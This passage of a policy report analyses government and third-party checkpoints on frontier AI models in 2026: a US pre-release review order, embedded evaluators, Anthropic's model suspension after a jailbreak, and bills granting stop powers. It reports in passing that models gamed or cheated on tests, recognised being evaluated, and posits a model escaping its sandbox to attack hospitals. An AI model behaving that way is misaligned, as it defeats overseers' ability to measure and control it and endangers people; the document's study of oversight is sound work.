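A legislature could fix part of this without creating a veto by requiring the regulator to reply to each internal-use summary within, say, 20 business days, either accepting it or listing what is missing. Work would continue in the meantime, so Heron's developer would lose no time, and a poor assessment would at least draw a written objection that a court or an auditor could read later. But the reply would be worth little unless the regulator had staff who could judge the evidence, and even they could learn only so much from a summary the developer wrote.

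## Checkpoints that give government access before release

A pre-release review window gives officials a fixed period to test a model before its release. By testing it themselves, they depend less on what the developer chose to document and can use secret knowledge of how attackers work. The main example is a US executive order of June 2026, which offers companies a voluntary review of this kind.

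### The executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Until then his administration had resisted rules that might slow AI companies. A law firm's analysis, republished by Mondaq (2026), attributes the change to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In April, Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos to selected partners first so they could strengthen their defences (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

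The signed order allows the government 30 days with a model. An earlier draft allowed 90, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the draft was very similar to the signed order and that the White House abruptly postponed it in late May, after inviting leading AI executives.

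It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret way of measuring how good a model is at hacking, and set a threshold on it.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on reaches the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. A model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model".
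3. The developer may give the government access to the covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, which get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

Under a further clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models.

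Under the text of the order, the window ends when the first partners outside government get the model. News reports often describe it as the 30 days before public release, which can come months later. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) reports that on the day of the signing, Anthropic extended Mythos to about 150 more organisations but held back a wider release until it had stronger safeguards. In a staged release like this one, federal testers would benefit from seeing the model early, but they would finish before the developer had built the safeguards meant for the public. Testing those safeguards would need a second period of access, which the order does not provide.

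The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into computers would fall outside the order. A model is also designated only if its developer starts the process by asking about it.

The NSA director's role has also drawn criticism, because the director helps set the threshold and then decides which models meet it, with nobody outside government to catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres have secure facilities and do not rely on money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. But an extra assessor would take time, and the window is already short.

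### What fits into 30 days

According to Epoch AI's data on models (2026), 49 days passed between OpenAI's releases of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so a 30-day review would take up about 60 per cent of that interval. The table compares the signed review window with the two lengths that officials and companies considered. The third column uses Anthropic's June 2026 estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months. The last column is based on the assumption that five companies each submit a model every 49 days.

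| Window | Share of a 49-day interval | Growth in task length during the review | Average number of models under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 29% | 8% | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 61% | 19% | 3.1 |
| 90 days | 184% | 67% | 9.2 |

If every model waits 30 days, each one arrives a month later, but the gap between releases is still 49 days, so the wait doesn't necessarily mean fewer releases. With a 90-day window, GPT-5.5 would have entered review 41 days before GPT-5.4 left it, so testers would have spent much of their time on a model that its developer had already surpassed. They would also have needed enough staff to examine about nine models at once, compared with three under the signed order.

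The actual delay may be shorter than 30 days, because a company can finish other work in the meantime. A company that already gives outside testers 20 business days under the EU Code could let federal testers work during the same weeks. If the testers find a serious flaw near the end, the delay grows, but the company needs that time to address the flaw.

Some in the industry still worry that government reviews will be slow. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) cites IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who wanted reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks". Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that oversight before release could slow innovation to Washington's speed.

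Thirty days cont「ains about 21 working days, roughly what Charnock and colleagues recommend for even the most basic level of access. That leaves testers little time for a human uplift study. The order also makes 30 days the maximum and sets no minimum, so a company could hand over its model for a week and still be taking part.

### The unpublished framework

The order left most of the practical details to a framework that the agencies were to design with developers. Three days before the deadline, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover, and whether it was truly voluntary.

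The agencies finished the framework on time, on 1 August, but its contents are still not public. Two days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. On 4 August officials briefed a selected group of companies. Semafor reported that even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that day, and it expected the framework to resemble evaluations already under way.

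Smaller companies and those that publish their models' weights were largely left waiting. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter in which more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. The White House had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, 2026), and appears not to have done so by early December.

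There is a good case for keeping the tests secret, but it does not justify hiding the procedure. If the questions were public, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and attackers could learn which abilities the government fears most. Officials could publish how a company applies, how long each step takes, what testers may do with the model and what happens if they find something serious, without revealing any test questions. Unless they publish these rules, nobody outside the briefing can tell whether the framework stays within the order's limits.

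### What earlier access produced

Governments were testing unreleased models long before the order. OpenAI has supported outside tests on early model versions since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), a questionnaire on company safety practices, OpenAI said that it had worked with the US and UK government institutes, and that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the final release candidates.

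Access to early versions helps because the developer still has time to fix what testers find, but the testers need enough time too. METR's time with o3 and o4-mini was relatively short, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. METR thought more effort would probably have drawn higher scores from the models. Even so, it noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. A year later, METR found heavy cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that early access had revealed the problem but had not led to a lasting fix.

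In the United States, most of this work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. On 5 May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. These agreements let it test models before and after release. According to Carvao, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and its work included attempts to get around safeguards. The order gives CAISI no definite job. It names CAISI's parent agency, NIST, only as one of the bodies to consult, and BGR's comparison suggests that the Commerce Department was a late addition to that list.

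The clearest reported effect of these evaluations is on safeguards. CAISI has said that its work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later patched. This is plausible, given how much both companies told government testers about their filters. But CAISI is judging its own work, and Carvao's account does not describe the flaws or how well the patches held. The claim also does not show that the evaluations changed release plans, because a company can patch a filter without delaying a launch.

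CAISI is also building its own tests. In October 2026, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* described DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, developed by the company Scale AI with CAISI. (The government had recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, and the best answered about 67 per cent of the questions correctly. More worryingly, models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. The organisers kept the questions private so that developers could not train on them. A government with such a test can compare models from different companies, which no single developer is well placed to do. Nobody has yet reported that a developer changed its safeguards because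 of DualChem.

The UK's experience shows how easily voluntary access can narrow. UK AISI tests models under agreements with the major developers, nearly all of which are American. In a letter published in September, the institute wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. The White House had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until a US review was over. In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes his warning to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when relying on another country's technology.

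If the reports about the White House are correct, a US review can reduce the time another country has with a model. The UK agreements don't give British officials the power to insist on that time. Two governments testing separately would probably find more problems than one would, since different methods tend to miss different things, so making one wait for the other is a real loss.

### Embedded evaluators

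A review window is temporary and opens only shortly before release. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed more continuous access, with outside evaluators working inside the company and having nearly the same access as its employees. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI that day.

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues for this access. Some of the worst risks arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every use and what staff do after an alarm. Someone who receives only the finished model cannot examine the company's internal use or its procedures, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. The attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of training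 and testing, fits this argument closely.

Embedded evaluators work for private organisations rather than the government, under terms agreed with the developer. Officials learn only what the evaluators publish or the developer passes on. The evaluators also have no power to stop development or release.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in carrying out the pledge. It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (UA.News, relaying TechCrunch). Anthropic can't block METR's publications. It can ask METR to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design, and METR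 may tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified.

Anthropic plans three tiers of outside evaluators, and only METR is in the top tier so far. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but may publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biological safety organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

Anthropic's choice of the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator is harder to reconcile with its own standard that evaluators should not depend on it financially. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture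 is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, so it may not be strictly dependent, but its managers still have a commercial reason to avoid a dispute with Anthropic.

#### What deep access found at Anthropic

The most informative results so far come from a separate project that began before the September pledge. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and had access to internal data and interviewed staff. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks about 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

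Much of that evidence concerned three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but not released. By then, none of them would have reached a review window tied to release. Staff who used the most capable one estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Such estimates, from informal polls and interviews, are much weaker evidence than the benchmark trend, but an outsider who waited for the release would not have had the estimates or the trend.

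In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but, unlike Anthropic, thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outside review should bring such disagreements to light, because a developer that judges its own threshold has an interest in the answer.

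Readers can't fully judge who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

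McCandlish's argument is reasonable, but it applies to almost anything that explains why progress is fast, and explaining that is the purpose of the report. METR now has narrower redaction terms as an embedded evaluator, but they didn't cover this project and have not yet been tested in a similar case. McCandlish also promised new safety measures in the coming weeks, but he did not attribute them to METR, so they can't yet be counted as a result of the review.

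#### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI's programme, announced in November, is more limited. Transluce, one of its assessors, states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Starting in early December, its staff have six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also read the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and tests.

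Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Embedding was meant to reveal what happens before release, so this restriction removes much of the public benefit. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them, but no government body is due to receive them. Transluce takes no payment and will report which access requests OpenAI refused. It expects a broader assessment in early 2027.

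The US broadcaster NPR reports that Apollo Research's agreement requires it to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. He is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but he does not think it meets Altman's pledge.

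The table compares the main arrangements with the federal window.

| Arrangement | Time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal review window | Up to 30 days | Covered models | Terms unpublished |
| METR's research study at Anthropic | 11 weeks | Internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Continuing since October 2026 | Similar to the company's own risk staff | Anthropic can ask to remove a few kinds of information |
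| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Selected models, training versions and staff | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from December 2026 | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | No results on internal-only models |

Evaluators who get more time inside a company still need enough people to read what they are allowed to see. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, an investigator quoted in Mother Jones, found that the agents' work often missed key details or was wrong or overconfident. Six researchers at Anthropic are a good start, but they have to follow a company whose output is accelerating.

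Embedded evaluators can watch training and internal use, and they have already publicly reported things that no release review would have uncovered. Federal testers with pre-release access can bring classified knowledge of hacking, and they do not depend on developers for business. A government could use both, for example by requiring embedded evaluators to alert it when they disagree with a developer about a threshold. Neither the order nor the companies' agreements currently provide for that.

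### Whether a voluntary review stays voluntary

The order contains no formal penalty for declining the federal review, and a company can release a model without telling anyone in government.

Several people in the industry doubt that this freedom will last. Tyler Saltsman, who runs the AI security company EdgeRunner AI, told TechTarget that voluntary schemes often become a market expectation, especially for companies that sell to government or to operators of critical infrastructure. Lisa Falzone, of the security company Athena, thought buyers could come to see a federal review as a meaningful sign of trust, and a company that opted out would then have to explain why. The law firm reached a similar conclusion in its Mondaq analysis, citing the risk of national security scrutiny and damage to a company's reputation.

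Customers may be the weaker source of pressure. Because the benchmark is secret and the framework unpublished, a buyer cannot tell what tests a reviewed model has passed, if any. A vendor could truthfully claim that federal testers had examined its model even if they had it for three days and found serious flaws. Careful buyers will probably give such a claim little weight until they know what the review involves.

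Pressure from the government is more credible. The same administration required Anthropic to suspend access to one frontier model, and it reportedly asked two companies to withhold models from British testers. Even without a threat from officials, a developer that has seen this will think carefully before refusing a 30-day review, especially if it also wants federal contracts.

The licensing clause offers less protection than it seems to. It prevents agencies from using this part of the order as authority for a mandatory licence, but it doesn't limit their powers under other laws and cannot bind Congress. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court against the government. If testers kept a model for 45 days, the developer would have to rely on any separate agreement it had with them.

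The review will therefore probably be close to compulsory for a few large developers with government business and optional for most others. This is uncomfortable for the large developers because informal pressure comes with no deadline for a decision and no right of appeal. Carvao, who supports testing before release, wants Congress to define a narrow class of models, set time limits and protect trade secrets. Such a legal duty would remove a company's right to refuse, but it might protect the company better than a voluntary scheme it feels unable to refuse.

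### Secret rules and large companies

The coalition that wrote to the White House argues that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories and leaves everyone else uninformed.

The most direct effect is on planning. A company that attended the August briefing can prepare its tests, staff and launch date around the review. As Semafor pointed out, a company that did not attend has to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms. It may lose weeks by submitting a model unnecessarily, or skip the review and find that a customer expected it.

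Trevor Horwitz, of the compliance company TrustNet, told TechTarget that established developers have more mature security programmes and can absorb a delay more easily. A large company can earn money from its existing models while it waits to release a new one, but a month's delay may leave a start-up with a single product without the revenue it expected for that month.

The choice of trusted partners could be even more valuable. Partners get early use of a powerful model, and its developer meets important customers before its rivals do. The order sets no public criteria for choosing partners, so an excluded hospital network or security company cannot tell whether it was unqualified or just unknown to the people choosing. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does. This would remove much of the suspicion about how partners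 are chosen, at little risk, since the criteria need not describe any model's abilities.

The charge has limits, though. The review covers models with advanced hacking ability, and the companies that make them are mostly large. The order favours smaller companies in this respect, because a small developer whose model falls well below the threshold avoids the review, while its larger competitors may lose up to a month on each release. The largest companies also had no access to the finished framework before 4 August, which makes it less likely that they wrote it to suit themselves, though they may have influenced it in earlier discussions.

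Developers of open-weight models have the strongest complaint. They publish their weights for anyone to download, so a staged release to trusted partners poorly suits them. They also cannot withdraw a model if someone later finds a flaw, which makes a review before release most valuable for them. Leaving them out of the briefing was a mistake for both safety and competition. The White House could correct it by publishing the procedure and briefing every developer whose next model might reach the threshold, while keeping the tests classified.

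## Checkpoints that can stop a model

On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend two models. Ten days earlier the president had signed the order on voluntary review, which expressly created no mandatory licensing. The administration used export-control powers, which the order did not change. Several bills would now create a statutory power to stop models. They differ on when officials may use it, who decides, and whether it covers models not yet released outside the company.

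### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

*Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026), traces the suspension to a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Another company had found one that worked on Anthropic's Fable 5 and told administration officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. The government then directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls normally restrict what can go to foreign countries or foreign nationals, but this directive had the effect of cutting off Fable 5 worldwide. A Wall Street Journal headline the memo cites attributes the crackdown to talks between Amazon's chief executive and US officials.

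The suspension lasted nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The administration then lifted the restrictions without explaining why, or what Anthropic had changed to make the model safe.

Sexton objects that no systematic evaluation had found Fable 5 riskier than other models, and that the government treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had similar capabilities, very differently. The evidence for that comparison is weak, because Sexton's source compared the two models as coding agents, and models that code equally well can differ in how easily a user gets past their safeguards. The complaint about process is stronger, because the administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. Customers therefore had reason to wonder whether the directive was about the jailbreak or that dispute, and the government gave them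 no way to tell.

The suspension was a severe consequence, but it had almost none of the other parts of a checkpoint. A tip from another company triggered it, no rule specified what evidence Anthropic had to provide, and the officials who received the tip were not the ones who had reviewed the model. The suspension still showed that the government can stop a hosted model everywhere without a new law.

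OpenAI soon faced a softer version of the same power. It had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this formalised government approval for the release of frontier models. OpenAI did wait for permission, which is the essential feature of a licence, but "formalised" is too strong because no published rule specified what the company had to show or how long it would wait.

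### China's registration of public services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China treats the filing as a registration required before launch.

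A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 describes the tests. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Human reviewers put at least 1,000 of these to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it ought to answer. The 5 per cent limit prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything.

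A pass mark like this is easy to administer. With 1,000 questions, the random error on a score of 90 per cent is about one percentage point, far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the test is more precise because it measures something simpler. The 31 risks mostly concern political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and people's legal rights, so a model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. The measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they do not cover training or internal deployment. China's regime shows that a government can run a checkpoint before release, but it offers little evidence about checkpoints for the dangers that worry American and British legislators.

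### Permission first, or an order afterwards

A licensing rule bars a developer from releasing a model until an official approves it, while a stop-order rule allows the release unless an official intervenes. Much of the practical difference arises when officials do nothing, because the model then stays off the market under licensing but can be released under a stop-order rule.

A 2023 framework from US Senator Blumenthal's office proposed that companies developing models such as GPT-4 register with an independent oversight body, which would grant licences on condition that they tested models before deployment and reported incidents. Representative Pramila Jayapal's newer plan would license companies as well as models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), any AI company valued at $1 billion or more would need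 a charter from Congress, renewed every ten years, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. The plan is still a framework and does not define "AI company".

Supporters compare AI with cars, medicines and nuclear energy, which American regulators check before they reach the public. The comparison is useful mainly because it draws attention to irreversible harm. Suppose that holding a model for a month costs society $500 million in lost benefits, and that a stop order after release would come too late to prevent the damage from a dangerous model. If the review would catch every dangerous model, holding is worthwhile when the chance of danger multiplied by the damage exceeds $500 million. The chance would have to be above 50 per cent for damage of $1 billion, but only above 0.5 per cent for damage of $100 billion. If the review catches only half of the dangerous models,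 these thresholds double to 100 per cent and 1 per cent, so holding a model to prevent $1 billion of damage would never be worthwhile.

The case for requiring permission in advance is strongest for rare, enormous harms and for models whose weights the developer plans to publish. Even the strong stop orders in one of the House bills would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them, so anyone else who had downloaded the weights could keep using them.

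One argument against licensing is that it protects companies that already have licences. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposed federal rules, describes mandatory audits and evaluations as a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier. How much this matters depends on where the law sets the threshold and who pays for the tests. Some legislators think licensing is too weak because it accepts that someone may eventually build the most dangerous systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

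The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, is a compromise that would require a government review but let the developer proceed if the review is late. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 30-day review by the NSA, with a possible extension of another 30 days. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deployment.

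### The bills before Congress

By early December, Congress had passed none of these proposals. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both chambers in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill through the House, but overriding a presidential veto would take 31 more votes there and 11 more in the Senate if every member voted. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

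#### MONITOR and SAFE

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the evaluation regime and rely on independent verification organisations to examine the models. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If so, developers would benefit mainly from being able to read the procedure in advance.

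The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

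The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. Anthropic estimated that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months. If that pace continues, the length would grow about 23-fold in those 18 months, and rules written around today's models would need a thorough revision before they applied.

#### The FRONTIER Act

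The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, contains the most detailed power to stop a model. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The harm must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The bill defines "imminent" only as "present or impending".

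The bill sets out a sequence:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary decides in writing that there is no time. The order lapses after 45 days at most.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show "adequate evidence" for the order. The hearing officer may be someone the Secretary has chosen.
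3. The Secretary may then issue a final order with written facts and reasons. This lasts up to 90 days and needs a new finding for each renewal.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court may set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but the order remains in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise.

For the first 45 days of an order, a court could therefore review it only on constitutional grounds, and the order could last 135 days before it came up for renewal. The whole Fable 5 suspension would have fallen within the provisional stage, perhaps before the hearing led to a decision. But the government would have had to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting the order, and to send Congress a copy within three days. Anthropic could also have applied to have the order lifted and received an answer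 within 14 days.

The Secretary must publish final orders and any decision to rescind an order, with redactions. If a provisional order lapses, the Secretary need only notify Congress, so the public would not necessarily be told.

The bill also tries to prevent a repeat of June by making this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But an official who claimed a lesser danger, or relied on an ordinary foreign-policy reason for an export control, could argue that the procedure did not apply.

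The Secretary might also not learn of a risk. Only a "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must have a licensed verifier. The verifier must alert the Secretary if a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk and also fails to reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines an acceptable level as one at which the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A model expected to bring $20 billion in benefits could meet that test even with a 10 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in damage, because the expected loss is only $10 billion. The verifier would have no duty to alert the Secretary about such a model, although the Secretary could still stop it.

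Trahan has since revised the bill. The July text would have prevented states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as risk reporting and audits. The revised bill would keep state laws that are more protective, according to a summary her office published on 19 November, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Politico reported that the revision also widens incident reporting and adds audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte has not signed on. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three main contenders because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

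#### Anthropic's draft

In October Politico reported that Anthropic was quietly offering legislators a bill of its own. The bill's threshold for harm is similar to the FRONTIER Act's, but the Commerce Department could not suspend a model itself. According to CNA, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and the bill would bar every other federal body from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. It would also override some state laws. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

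Anthropic has since changed, or at least broadened, its position. On 30 November, Amodei outlined principles for legislation that would require a risk assessment before a company trains or internally deploys an advanced model, and would let the government block models it considers unsafe. He also suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

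#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced this bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, an ability largely assumed in the other proposals. After certain incidents, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

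The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that a company offers to others, if they earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A covered incident must also take place outside "structured testing". As Broadband Breakfast points out, the Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not have covered that attack, which happened just before it.

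The table compares the main proposals, using the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

| Proposal | Power | Who decides | Grounds | Reach before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Withhold approval for release | Commerce Department | Result of the licensing review | Approval attaches to release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Block release; issue emergency halts | Commerce Secretary | Failure to meet standards, or unacceptable danger | Tests before internal use; limits on capability growth |
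| American AI Security Act | Hold release for up to 60 days and require changes | NSA | Cyber, chemical, biological or radiological threats | Review comes just before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Suspend or restrict for 45 days, then 90 at a time | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Training and internal use |
| Anthropic's draft | Suspend a model | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk above a set level of harm | Release or use |
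| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a slowdown or shutdown | Homeland Security | A covered incident | None for systems not offered to others |

### The British committee

The UK has no equivalent power, and a House of Commons committee wants to change that. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in British AI safety policy. They include the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment, the absence of safety evidence before release, insufficient controls on training and internal deployment, and insufficient safeguards for irreversible release.

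The committee praises UK AISI but notes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when a company and a public body disagree about safety. In a similar disagreement between METR and Anthropic over an early-warning threshold, the company made the final decision. The committee would have the government, accountable to Parliament, decide what risk is acceptable, with researchers advising. It says a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm may be needed alongside new powers.

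A British order would have a shorter reach than an American one, because firms based in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Ministers could keep a model off the British market, but they could not stop a training run in California. This may be why the committee is also gathering evidence on a global convention, which it hopes the UK can help secure in 2027.

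### One emergency under three proposals

Staff begin using Heron, the imaginary model from the reporting calendar, on 1 July 2027, ahead of a launch on 14 September. On Monday 2 August, an independent evaluator testing it inside the company concludes that Heron could escape its sandbox and attack hospital networks at any time, and that more than 50 people could die. This example assumes that each bill is fully in force and that Heron's benefits do not outweigh the risk.

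Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, by Thursday 5 August. The Secretary can serve a provisional order that day without warning. It takes effect immediately and stops staff from using Heron, including fine-tuned copies. If the company waits until 15 August to request a hearing, the decision is due by 14 September, the planned launch date. Without a final order, the suspension ends no later than 19 September. The weak point is that the bill sets no deadline for the Secretary to act on the referral, and staff can keep using the model until the order arrives.

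Anthropic's draft also gives the evaluator 72 hours to report, but the period starts when the assessment ends. If the evaluator finds the danger on 2 August and completes the rest of its work on 27 August, the report to Commerce is due on 30 August, four weeks after the discovery. A responsible evaluator would call Commerce sooner, but the law should not rely on that. Commerce would then have to persuade a judge. This need not take long, because in an emergency a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order, initially for up to 14 days, without hearing the other side.

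The AI Kill Switch Act does not require anyone to report the problem to Homeland Security, because the company has not offered Heron to others and the evaluator found the problem during a structured test. Even if Heron were widely sold and the incident had happened in ordinary use, the company would have 15 days to report it, and the department would have to consult other officials before acting.

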